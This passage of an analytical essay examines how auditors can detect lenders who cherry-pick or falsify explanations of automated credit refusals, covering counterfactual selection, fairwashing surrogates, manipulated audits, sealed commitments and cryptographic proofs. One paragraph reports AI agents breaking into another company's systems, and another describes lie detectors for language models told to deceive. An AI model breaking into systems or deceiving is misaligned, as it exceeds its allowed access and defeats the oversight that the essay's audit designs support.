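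Weak enforcement also explains part of the gap. HmbBfDI concluded 15 proceedings in the first nine months of 2025 and described only the credit card case as concerning automated decisions. Six fines went to employees of the police and other public authorities who had looked people up in official databases without a work reason. BlnBDI opened 35 proceedings against police officers in 2023 and imposed 32 fines, mostly over similar lookups. It is much easier to prove such a lookup than to show that a truthful letter omits something it should have included.

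American federal enforcement has become less strict since early 2025, as the end of the Citibank order illustrates, but a lack of interest can't explain the absence of cases about selected explanations before then. The CFPB had technologists working with its examiners, tested lenders' models itself and had published two circulars on reasons for refusals. If it had found a selected explanation, it would probably have wanted to publicise it, though perhaps without naming the lender.

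Some selected explanations may also be hidden in cases about other violations. An authority that discovered Bob's model would charge him with sex discrimination, which is easier to prove than a misleading choice of true reasons and carries heavier consequences. His letter to Alice would at most become a second charge, as the false notices did in the Citibank case. Cases where the concealed factor is lawful but embarrassing would be the hardest to find, because no discrimination claim would lead an investigator to the letters.

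The two German companies accepted their fines, and Citibank and Earnest settled, so no court had to decide how much a truthful explanation may omit, and the legal limits remain unclear. The Amsterdam courts did rule on what drivers must receive, but Uber's explanations had not been accepted as complete beforehand.

Difficulty of detection is the best supported of the possible reasons for the missing cases, because it also explains why the known cases involve empty answers, internal records or investigations of a lender's whole process. We can't infer from this how many selected explanations there are. If an authority does find one, it may well be while looking for something else. Massachusetts, for example, came across a drop-down menu while investigating a lender's underwriting and advertising.

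## What an auditor can detect at each level of access

Auditors, meaning anyone outside the deployer who checks its explanations, have different levels of access. Massachusetts could compare Earnest's menu of reasons with its models because the state had the power to investigate the company, whereas Alice has only a letter. Other auditors may fall somewhere in between.

| What the auditor has | What she can check |
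|---|---|
| The whole stated procedure, including seeds and the ranking rule | Whether the explanation sent ranks first |
| The model and method, but not the seeds | Whether the explanations look like the method's usual output |
| A surrogate and the decisions it explains | Whether the surrogate errs differently for different groups |
| Answers to her own test cases | Whether the answers fit data from elsewhere |
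| Letters only | Whether the letters contradict each other |

### The whole procedure

At best, an auditor gets the explanation specification as the deployer states it. She can regenerate all the candidates and check whether the deployer sent the top-ranked one. Hinns and colleagues tried this on the Adult Income data, acting as both the provider and the auditor. They trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and ran the counterfactual generator DiCE with ten seeds for each person, so the provider had ten runs to choose from. The provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

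In one version, the provider claimed to send each person the counterfactual closest to their real data. The auditor checked ten people and found the claim was false, because some had been sent counterfactuals further from their data than other candidates. In the other version, the provider claimed to send the counterfactual with the fewest changes. The auditor found no discrepancy for the same ten people, but when she checked 100 people, she found eight who could have been sent a candidate with fewer changes.

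What the auditor could detect depended on the stated rule. Two candidates are rarely at the same distance, but many change the same number of facts, so when the rule counted changes, the provider could often send a tied candidate that did not change sex. The auditor compared only the number of changes, so a fixed rule for breaking ties would have given her more to check.

Detection also depends on sample size. If 8% of a provider's explanations contain evidence of adversarial compliance, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of including none of them. The auditor would need a sample of 36 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

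If the auditor finds a candidate that ranks above the provider's explanation under the stated rule, she has proved that the provider departed from that rule, though not why. Finding no such candidate proves much less. To show that an explanation ranks first, she must compare it with every other candidate. She can do this for ten seeds, but not if the procedure allows any seed, because another run might always produce a new candidate. Even a complete check of ten seeds covers only what the provider disclosed. If the provider tried 1,000 seeds and disclosed ten under which its favourite explanation ranks first, it would pass. A successful rerun therefore shows that the explanation could have come from the stated procedure, but not that the provider considered no others.

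### When the seeds are missing

An auditor without the random seeds can't reproduce a particular explanation. She could instead check whether the deployer's explanations are worse on average than the method's usual output, since avoiding some features should lower the quality of the explanations.

Hinns and colleagues measured how excluding sensitive features affects the number of features that counterfactual explanations change. They tried 50 seeds for the model and, separately, 50 seeds for the counterfactual program. For each of these 100 settings, they explained the same 500 people twice, once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones excluded. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones.

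This can happen because DiCE's random mode stops at the first combination of changes that reverses the decision, so excluding features that rarely help can lead it to a short answer sooner. A ban on some changes still can't shorten the shortest possible explanation.

The restriction made no such improvement in the other 75 pairs, so it usually left a trace. The auditor can't see that trace because she has one average and no matching unrestricted run to compare it with. Changing the seed moved the averages by about as much as the restriction did, and sometimes by more. The same was true of distance and of how realistic the counterfactuals looked. Switching to another of DiCE's search methods made an even larger difference. A slightly poor average could therefore come from an unlucky seed, another search method or deliberate selection.

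These comparisons used quality scores, and a letter that omits gender can still score well. Counting how often each feature appears might work better. If the auditor runs the method herself and finds that it changes sex, relationship or marital status for one person in ten, the chance that 50 explanations would all avoid those features is about 0.5%. She would need the model and the method, but not the seeds. Finding none of those features in the 50 explanations would show that the deployer had excluded them or discarded explanations that mentioned them.

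### Scores for explanation quality

An auditor who can query the model can also score explanations one at a time, without knowing how the deployer produced them. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* tested whether such scores can detect manipulated feature attributions. Its models, built on German Credit and two criminal justice datasets, used only race or gender to make decisions, but SHAP or LIME would attribute those decisions to a harmless feature. A good score should rate an explanation that names the protected feature above one that names the harmless feature.

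| Score | What it measures | Failures in ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| PGU | How much the model's output moves when someone alters the features that the explanation calls unimportant | 7 |
| PGI | The same for the features that the explanation calls important | 3 |
| AXE | How well the features named as important predict the model's decisions about real people | 0 |

PGU and PGI depend on altered records, which may describe people who could not exist. A model can treat such records differently from real ones. AXE uses only real records. It finds the people most similar to the applicant on the feature that the explanation names, then checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about her.

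The paper that introduced AXE also reports this test, which suited the method because one feature settled every decision. AXE could recover at least 95% of the decisions from that feature, compared with 68% to 77% from the harmless ones. Bob's model gives up to 40 points for income and 20 for being a man, so income might well predict his decisions better than gender does. AXE could then give a high score to an explanation that names income. The score would be right, because income does matter, but the auditor could not learn from it that Bob had left out gender.

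### A surrogate and the decisions it explains

Some deployers publish a surrogate but keep the model private. A group of applicants can still give an auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor can run the surrogate on the same people. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for fairwashing that needs only the applicants' data, the decisions and the surrogate's outputs, plus each person's gender or other group.

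Comparing the surrogate's overall fidelity for men and women does not detect Rule B, which makes Bob look three times as fair as he is, because Rule B agrees with his model on 45 of 50 men and 45 of 50 women. The test therefore separates the people the model approved from those it refused. The table does this for Rule B and for Rule A, the surrogate with the same 30-point gap as the model, assuming that Rule A makes two errors of each kind in each group.

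| | Model approved, rule approves too | Model refused, rule approves |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, men | 28 of 30 (93%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Rule A, women | 13 of 15 (87%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Rule B, men | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Rule B, women | 15 of 15 (100%) | 5 of 35 (14%) |

The rates for men and women differ by 7 and 4 points under Rule A, and by 17 and 14 points under Rule B. Rule B shrinks the approval gap because all its errors with men are refusals and all its errors with women are approvals. The test combines the differences in rates into one number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both groups have identical rates. A surrogate fails if this number exceeds a threshold.

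Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on Adult Income, Marketing and COMPAS, with four types of complex model and two types of surrogate. The divergence grew as the surrogates made the models look fairer. For decision trees imitating a random forest on COMPAS, halving the apparent gap quadrupled the divergence. The difference between an honest surrogate and a fairwashed one could exceed 0.6.

The paper also examines how much of a gap a deployer could still hide if it knew about the test. One COMPAS model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the deployer could pass with a faithful surrogate that had no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. The paper describes the test as robust, but in this example the stricter threshold still let the deployer hide half of the gap.

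A threshold close to zero would flag honest deployers. Rule A reproduces Bob's gap exactly, yet its error rates for men and women differ slightly. A surrogate with identical error rates for both groups makes an unfair model look fairer, even if nobody intends it. For example, one that approved 90% of the people Bob's model approves and 10% of those it refuses would approve 58% of men and 34% of women, a gap of 24 points instead of 30. The auditor has to choose a threshold that allows for such differences, and the right value varies with the data and the model.

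The test covers only one measure of fairness, equal approval rates. Its inputs let the auditor calculate the gap in the model's own approval rates, at least among the people who came forward, so she doesn't need the surrogate to suspect discrimination. But the test can provide evidence that the deployer's account of its model is misleading.

### Answers to the auditor's own test cases

With query access, an auditor could expose Bob by submitting Alice's record twice, the second time with the gender changed. The system would refuse the first application and approve the second. This assumes that the system treats the auditor's queries as it would real applications, but it may behave differently under audit.

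*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) still called it an open question whether practical audits could withstand manipulation. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, proposed that the auditor collect her own labelled data, meaning records for which she already knows the right answer. She then checks whether the deployer's answers treat the groups equally and whether they match her labels about as well as an honest model's would. Answers that treat the groups equally but match her labels poorly suggest manipulation.

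The deployer must not know the auditor's data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a deployer that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always give answers that pass both checks, if such answers exist. The auditor therefore cannot rely on public datasets. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes using cryptography to hide the auditor's queries from the deployer, so that her data need not stay secret.

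Bob can deceive an auditor even when she has private data, because honest models also make mistakes. Suppose the best honest models get 20 of 100 applicants wrong, so the auditor accepts up to 20 mismatches. If Bob's real answers mismatch her labels 12 times, he can falsify eight other answers. With 50 men and 50 women, each falsified answer changes the gap in approval rates by two points, so he can hide up to 16 points of it.

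In experiments on American census data and photographs of celebrities, deployers could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between two groups. When the researchers increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the difference a deployer could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four settings, recognising whether a person in a photo is smiling. That task is easy, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can be strict. Predicting who will repay a loan is much harder, and nobody knows whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

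Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much it helps an auditor to see inside the model, query it more or use more computing power. They trained neural networks to audit well over a thousand small classifiers, each with five inputs. In one task, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real output or its output for a different input. In another, it had to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups.

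| | Detecting falsified answers | Estimating the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | No better than guessing | Accurate with 100 queries and a large enough auditing network |
| More access to the model's internals | Helped most | Cut the error by 1 to 3 points |
| More queries | Helped up to about 100 per model, if the auditor had access | Cut the error by 4 to 10 points with a large auditing network |
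| More computing power | Rarely helped | Cut the error by 2 to 10 points |

Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that the auditing network rates a random falsified answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With decisions alone, the network stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its data and computing power, because a yes or no doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. On average, seeing the score behind the decision added 0.08, seeing the model's last internal layer added another 0.06, and seeing its first layer added another 0.05.

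The auditor in this experiment had no independent labels to compare the decisions with. Such labels are why Garcia Bourrée and colleagues could detect some manipulation from decisions alone. A regulator that can't inspect the model might therefore do better to collect repayment data from other lenders than to send more queries.

The experiment differs greatly from an audit of a bank. The researchers generated the data artificially and trained the detector on about 1,050 models for which they knew which answers were false, and no regulator has such a collection. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent every kind of audit. The broad pattern is still plausible for lending, where a regulator would need many decisions to estimate approval rates and information beyond the decisions to detect false answers.

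Lie detection is also relevant when a deployer's letters come from a language model. Detectors trained to tell lies from honest replies in four open models scored 0.78 to 0.91 from the text alone, depending on the model, and access to one internal layer added 0.13 on average. With the most data and access they reached 0.99, but they scored only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. The training lies came from models told to deceive. A letter that wrongly blames collateral because the model produced a plausible reason is a different kind of falsehood, so a detector like this could easily miss it.

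Explanations can also reduce the number of questions an auditor has to ask. *XAudit* (2022) found large reductions on average in its experiments, though the theoretical reduction varied greatly with the explanation method. It left open what happens when explanations are incorrect, which is the case that matters most if the deployer has a reason to mislead.

### Pooling the letters

Applicants who have nothing but their letters can compare them. Only refused applicants get a refusal letter, so Alice is unlikely to find the man with her record whom Bob approved, but two refusals can be enough. Suppose Bob also refuses a man who earns €20,000 and has been in his job for two years, and truthfully tells him that he needed to earn €15,000 more (35 + 10 + 20 = 65). Bob also refuses a woman who earns €36,000 and has been in her job for three years, which gives her 51 points. She earns more than the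 man was told he needed and has held her job for longer, so something other than income and tenure must have counted against her.

Each letter is true on its own, but together they point to a factor that neither mentions. This works because Bob uses only three inputs. With sixty, the two applicants would almost certainly differ in many other ways, and he could say so.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) formalizes this problem. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to describe the model for a region of similar people, such as "we refuse applicants who earn under €25,000 and have been in their job for less than two years". The auditor has a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and wants to know how often the rules are wrong about the people they cover. She learns nothing about a rule unless her sample contains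 other people in its region.

The number of cases an auditor needs grows in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of people covered by the narrowest rule. If that rule covers one applicant in 10,000, 1,000 letters will usually include nobody else it covers. The researchers prove that with too few cases, every auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a badly wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations.

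The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example with d inputs, every explanation based on a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of people. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model.

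That conclusion is about guarantees. According to the paper's discussion, rule-based explanations of data with few inputs can be checked, and a group that only wants to catch a false statement may need just one counterexample. If Bob tells everyone that he lends to people earning at least €35,000, one refused woman who earns €38,000 proves him wrong. The theory also leaves out SHAP, whose explanations don't specify which other people they apply to. And a rule can pass the test but mislead people in some other way.

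### Conflicting justifications

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2022) studied what pooling reveals when a decision-maker justifies its decisions with statistics that have nothing to do with how it reached them. They used COMPAS data on 6,172 criminal defendants. Each justification named a few facts about the defendant, other than race, sex or age, and stated that past defendants with the same facts were significantly more, or less, likely to reoffend than defendants in general.

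When justifications could use up to two facts, about 91% of the COMPAS predictions had at least one justification that supported them. For 68% of the people, one justification supported calling them high-risk and another supported calling them low-risk. A defendant who saw only her own case could check the statistic in her justification against public records and find it correct. There are so many combinations of facts to try that some will pass a significance test by chance.

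The researchers then pooled the justifications and, for each one, calculated how many of the people it could describe had received the same decision. They did this for COMPAS and three invented systems. The table gives the results for justifications with up to three facts.

| Basis of the decisions | Decisions with a supporting justification | Matching people with the same decision | The same, if justifications may mention race |
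|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 92% | 67% | 69% |
| Race alone | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Whether the person reoffended | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Chance | 83% | 50% | 50% |

The justifications conflicted under every system. Even the system that always predicted correctly reached only 67%, because a sentence about three facts can't capture everything that distinguishes two people. The system based on race reached 62%, and nobody could set a threshold between those two figures without already knowing the systems. Conflicts in a pool of letters may therefore come from bad faith or from simplification.

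The last column gives a much clearer signal. When justifications could mention race, agreement rose from 62% to 92% for the race-based system but barely changed for the others. An auditor who knows each person's race and the decision they received can make this comparison without any explanation from the deployer. Zhou and Joachims therefore doubt that a right to explanation helps much in checking a whole system. Their race-based system was an extreme case, though, and the rise would be smaller in a model like Bob's, where gender is one of three factors.

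### Where detection becomes impossible

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor can't detect cherry-picking if she knows nothing about the model, the explanation method or the ranking rule. For any explanation she can imagine, some model and method would produce it, so she can't tell whether the explanation in the letter ranks first or the deployer had a better one.

This assumption is strong, because auditors usually know something about the model. Many retail banks, for example, use scorecards that add up points, although no law requires them to. Suppose a lender claims to use such a scorecard, with income and gender as its inputs. It tells a woman who earns €40,000 that she would have got the loan with €55,000, and a man who earns €60,000 that he would have got it with €45,000. A scorecard that gives each euro a fixed value can't produce both results, because more income would have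 to raise her score and lower his. The lender must have misdescribed its model or given at least one false explanation.

The two letters that Bob sent to the man on €20,000 and the woman on €36,000 are consistent with Bob using a scorecard, because a scorecard can include gender as an input. But if Bob had told the auditor that his scorecard adds points only for income and job tenure, the two letters would prove him wrong.

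## Fixing the explanation procedure in advance

An auditor can use two letters to prove Bob wrong only if he has already told her what his scorecard contains. Lawmakers could make every deployer's explanations checkable in the same way by requiring it to commit to a method of explaining its decisions before it knows whom it will refuse. Hinns and colleagues prefer this to looking for cherry-picked explanations afterwards, because ordinary variation between runs hides cherry-picking so well.

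### A sealed commitment

A lender can bind itself to an explanation procedure with little effort. It puts the whole specification, including the seeds and the tie-breaking rule, into one file and computes the file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The lender keeps the file and sends the hash to a regulator or a public register, which dates it. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It must be binding, so that the lender cannot produce another file with the same hash, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. Someone could guess a scorecard as small as Bob's by hashing likely versions, so the lender should add a long random number to the file before computing the hash.

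If an applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the file, check it against the dated hash and rerun the procedure. This prevents the lender from changing its ranking rule after seeing the candidate explanations. Hinns and colleagues add that a specification should limit the search by number of steps, not running time, because a faster computer may find different explanations in the same time.

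Even if the random seed must be fixed in advance, a lender could try thousands on past applicants and commit to the one whose explanations mention gender least. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender commits to a random number in advance, the applicant sends another with her request, and the software derives its random draws from the sum, so neither can steer the result. Hinns and colleagues suggest a simpler option, in which a policy fixes a set of seeds beforehand and the lender combines the results from all of them.

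The lender can still seal any rule it likes, including "as few changes as possible, but never gender". The register must accept only one file per system at a time, or a lender could file ten and open whichever one fits the disputed letter. The lender might also not use the model it filed, so somebody has to compare that model with real decisions. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which proposes recording the hash of a fraud-detection model when a company starts using it, notes that a compromised server could still run a different one.

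The main expense is keeping every old version of the model and its software working for as long as applicants can sue, since filing a hash costs almost nothing.

### A method set by the regulator

A regulator could choose the explanation method, its settings and the baseline for a whole industry. Two lenders with the same model would then have to give the same applicant the same reasons, and no lender could choose a baseline to keep an awkward factor out of its letters. The interpretation of Regulation B partly does this by naming two baselines, but Alice's American lender still had a choice.

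To fix an explanation method in advance, the regulator would have to decide which properties it is willing to give up. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The table shows four of the methods and four of the properties.

| Method | Names only factors that matter | Misses no factor that matters | Stable when the data change slightly | Short |
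|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The scores are rough, because ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers then changed every one after going back to the literature. It is still plausible that SHAP would give fuller letters and counterfactuals would give shorter ones that leave more out. SHAP's high scores also assume exact calculation. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP with new background samples, the top factor often changed, so the regulator would have to fix the background sample too.

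The lender would still choose its model, the inputs and their names. The main drawback is that a regulator's mistake would affect every lender, and regulations are slow to change. Hinns and colleagues therefore want separate standards for each field. In banking, for example, the standards would cover ranking rules, the facts that a counterfactual may change, types of model and reporting.

### Keeping every candidate

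A lender that generates ten explanations and sends one could be required to keep the other nine. If an investigator found that the lender had rejected every explanation that mentioned gender, that would be evidence of selection and probably of motive. Earnest's settlement requires detailed records of each decision but doesn't require the lender to keep unused explanations.

Storage is cheap, since ten candidate explanations for each of a million applicants, at one kilobyte each, fill only ten gigabytes. The legal burden is larger, because the GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, and a claimant's lawyer would ask for the discarded candidates first. This burden has the useful side effect of giving lenders a reason to generate only one candidate.

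The duty to archive candidate explanations also gives companies a reason to experiment on a computer that keeps no records, so the archive would omit those experiments. Tamper-proof storage doesn't solve this. *Who Audits the Auditor?* makes the same point about blockchain records, which preserve whatever the company submitted without showing that it computed the result honestly. The duty also doesn't affect a lender whose software never searches for counterfactuals that change gender, because that lender can hand over every candidate and none will mention gender.

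The duty would help most when an employee testifies that the lender ran the software without recording it. Her testimony would prove a breach, and no one would have to decide which explanation was best.

### Replaying decisions drawn at random

Every quarter, a regulator could pick refusals at random, rerun the sealed procedure on the applicants' data and compare the results with the letters the applicants received. If a lender departs from its procedure in 1% of its letters, checking 299 cases gives the regulator a 95% chance of finding at least one departure. The required sample is practically the same size whether the lender refused fifty thousand people that year or five million.

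The lender must not influence which cases are drawn for testing. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for American banks to prove fairness statistics to their examiners. The bank first commits to all its records, and the examiner then sends a random number that determines which ones to test, so the bank can't fill the sample with favorable cases. The paper's own trial, however, used a fixed, published string instead of an unpredictable number.

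The regulator also needs to run the model, since the auditing networks that Goyal and colleagues trained could not detect substituted answers from decisions alone. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside inquiry that lacked this power. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An examiner who replayed loan decisions on such terms would see only what the lender chose to show.

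Replay lets the regulator check whether the lender followed its procedure, but not whether the procedure was a good one. It takes staff time on both sides, and the lender must store each applicant's data as they were on the day of the decision. Uddin and colleagues point out that it also threatens confidentiality, since every additional examiner who receives a bank's model or customer records adds to the risk of a leak.

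### Proving an explanation without showing the model

A cryptographic check needs no access to the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that it has done a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof to produce such proofs for LIME explanations.

LIME explains a decision by generating fictional applicants similar to the real one, running the model on each, and fitting a weighted sum to the outputs. The factors with the largest weights become the explanation. With ExpProof, the lender publishes a commitment to its model and sends each applicant a decision, an explanation and a proof. The proof shows that the fictional applicants were generated from the agreed random numbers, that the outputs came from the committed model, and that the weights fit those outputs almost as well as any weights could. Redoing the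 fit inside the proof would be slow, so the lender supplies a lower bound on the smallest possible error. If the error of the reported weights is close to that bound, it must also be close to the smallest possible error.

The researchers tested ExpProof on three public datasets, two of them about credit. Each explanation used 300 invented people. The table gives the results for neural networks. BorderLIME is a variant for applicants far from the threshold.

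| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

At that speed, a server with 64 processors could produce about 1,200 ordinary LIME proofs a day, which might be enough for a small lender. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units, or a few hundred weights, and the forests had only five or six trees, while the bank in the earlier example uses several hundred trees. The proof system also needs rounded weights, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1%.

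A lender that must supply a valid proof can't decide with one model and explain with another, swap models for particular applicants, or rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes. However, the proof certifies only that the lender ran LIME properly, and LIME came last or joint last on six of the seven properties that Sovrano and colleagues scored. The certified explanation may even be empty. If an applicant is far below the threshold, the model refuses all the hypothetical applicants LIME generates around her, so LIME's weights have no difference in outcome to explain. Alice, who was 20 points short, could receive a valid proof of an empty explanation. BorderLIME avoids this by searching outward from the applicant in random directions until it finds a hypothetical applicant the model would approve, and explaining the decision there.

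ExpProof also lets the lender keep the explanation settings secret, including the number of factors to list. These settings should be public when the lender may have something to hide, because a lender could commit to a bad setting in secret and still give every applicant a valid proof.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a company that uses XGBoost, a popular program for building models out of many decision trees, prove that its private model came from running a public training procedure on data it has committed to. If those data include gender and a history of lending mostly to men, an honestly trained model will probably still learn to favor men.

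In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) extend proven explanations to images. They use small neural networks to check satellite pictures of forests before an organisation issues carbon credits. If someone disputes a result, a human jury decides using a map, backed by a proof, of the image regions that influenced the network.

These proofs are not yet practical for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and that most systems build one proof for the whole model, so memory limits the model's size. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and rated the technique as still needing research and development. A lender that uses a language model to read applications therefore can't rely on such proofs. The practical alternative is a secure enclave, a sealed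 part of a processor that certifies which program it is running. Uddin and colleagues describe enclaves as almost as fast as ordinary computing. However, the examiner has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken Intel's enclaves before.

### Explanation cards

Unlike these designs, the explanation cards of Günther and colleagues tell the applicant how long the advice she receives will hold. Their sample loan card, which advises saving 100 marks, warns that opening a checking account or changing jobs could undo the advice. It also states that saving more does no harm, and that applicants under 26 and a half with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved get the same refusal and the same advice.

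Each part corresponds to a mathematical condition. Let f be the model's score, t the threshold, x₀ the applicant and x_C the counterfactual. The advice is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature further keeps the score at t or above. It is stable if there is a box of values around x_C in which f(x) ≥ t for every x. It is stable around the input if there is a box around x₀ in which the model refuses everyone and would approve each of them after the same change:

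f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of box is enough to make a counterfactual informative, even about a complex model. The card also shows the size of the box, which matters because a tiny box is useless in practice. According to another of their cards, someone with a bachelor's degree would receive a favourable income prediction if she got a master's and worked 32 hours a week instead of 25. This holds only if she stops her education at the master's, a condition she would be unlikely to guess.

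They designed a second type of card for doctors who see SHAP values. In their example, age gets a share of −0.22 in the predicted heart-disease risk of a 43-year-old patient. The card also shows the shares for the 50 most similar patients and a band for how much the prediction moves when only age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to read the shares as the effect of growing older.

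Providers can generate cards automatically from templates once they have found the boxes. This is easy for a single decision tree, where each path defines a box, but much harder for a large forest. No study has tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and a card does not prove that the provider calculated it honestly. Günther and colleagues offer the cards as an aid to honest interpretation, so they would constrain an adversarial lender only if it had to send them under one of the stricter designs.

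### Interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Hinns and colleagues cite her proposal as a way to avoid the manipulation that black boxes allow. Because an interpretable model's own workings serve as the explanation, it needs no surrogate or search for counterfactuals.

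Using an additive model also settles some of the disagreement between explanation methods. A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate terms, one per input, as in Bob's scorecard. Günther and colleagues note that an input's SHAP value then depends on that input alone. It equals the applicant's points for the input minus the average points for that input in the background data.

The lender can still change the explanation by choosing the background data used to calculate the average. Alice gets no points for gender. If half of the people in the background data are men, the average is 10 and gender's share of her result is −10. If Bob uses only women, the average and gender's share are both zero.

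Bob's model was interpretable, but that didn't help Alice because only Bob could see it. It would help her to see the whole table of points, with her own points beside the maximum for each input. She would see that she got 0 out of 20 for gender. The table would need no baseline, because a baseline is needed only to shorten the full list to a few reasons. A scorecard with six or ten factors fits on one page, but a model with several hundred trees has no equivalent one-page table. This is the best argument for Rudin's proposal.

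Lenders would object to publishing the table because competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. Interpretable models may also be less profitable. Esposito and colleagues cite a study of credit scoring that found annual returns 15 to 20 basis points higher with the best black-box models than with explainable ones. On €100 million of lending, that is €150,000 to €200,000 a year, which is not an obviously prohibitive cost.

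### One dishonest lender under every design

Suppose Bob wants to keep gender out of every letter and knows which design the law imposes on him. He could pick a convenient candidate explanation for each letter, bar gender from the explanation procedure for everyone, file one model and decide with another, or replace gender in his model with a proxy, such as years of part-time work. The table shows where each design would expose him.

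| Design | Picks letter by letter | Bars gender from all explanations | Decides with another model | Uses a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitment | When someone reruns it | When someone opens the file | When someone reruns it | No |
| Regulator's method | When someone reruns it | When someone reruns it | When someone reruns the filed model | No |
| Keeping candidates | Yes, if he keeps them all | No | No | No |
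| Random replay | Yes, with enough cases | Only if the examiner reads the rule | Yes, with enough cases | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, at once | Only if the settings are public | Yes, at once | No |
| Explanation card | Only if it must describe similar applicants | Only if it must describe similar applicants | No | No |
| Full table of points | Yes | Yes | No | Shows the stand-in |

Bob can defeat several designs by barring gender from all explanations, because they test whether he follows his own rule. Prohibiting the explanation procedure from excluding any protected characteristic used as an input would close this gap with almost no added burden.

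The regulator catches Bob only if it prescribes a suitable method. Suppose it prescribes a comparison with the average of people who barely passed, and there are ten of them. Eight are men with 30 points for income, 15 for job tenure and 20 for gender. Two are women with 40 for income and 25 for tenure, the only way for a woman to reach the pass mark of 65. The averages are 32, 17 and 16, so Alice falls short by 2 points on income, 2 on tenure and 16 on gender, and Bob has to list gender first. But suppose the regulator instead prescribes the nearest counterfactual, with distances rescaled by the ranges in which Bob's model gives points. Then earning €10,000 more and having two more years of tenure is a smaller change than being a man, and the law would require Bob to send the letter he wanted to send.

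The advice on Bob's explanation card would be valid whatever Alice's gender, because he lends to anyone who earns €40,000 and has five years in the job. He could truthfully write that her gender does not affect the advice. But the paragraph on similar applicants would expose his discrimination. It would have to read something like: "Women who earn between €30,000 and €40,000 and have been in their jobs for at least three years are refused and get the same advice." Bob can't leave out the word "women", because his model approves every man in that range. Günther and colleagues require only one of the two paragraphs for a card to be informative, so he could drop the one on similar applicants unless the law required it.

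Checking the letters alone cannot catch the stand-in, because a letter that gives Alice's years of part-time work as the reason would be true and might be complete. A regulator would have to compare approval rates for men and women. Uddin and colleagues show that a bank could prove such a gap without revealing its model. They used 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, and the combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. Their system cannot yet handle boosted trees, the type of model that XGBoost builds.
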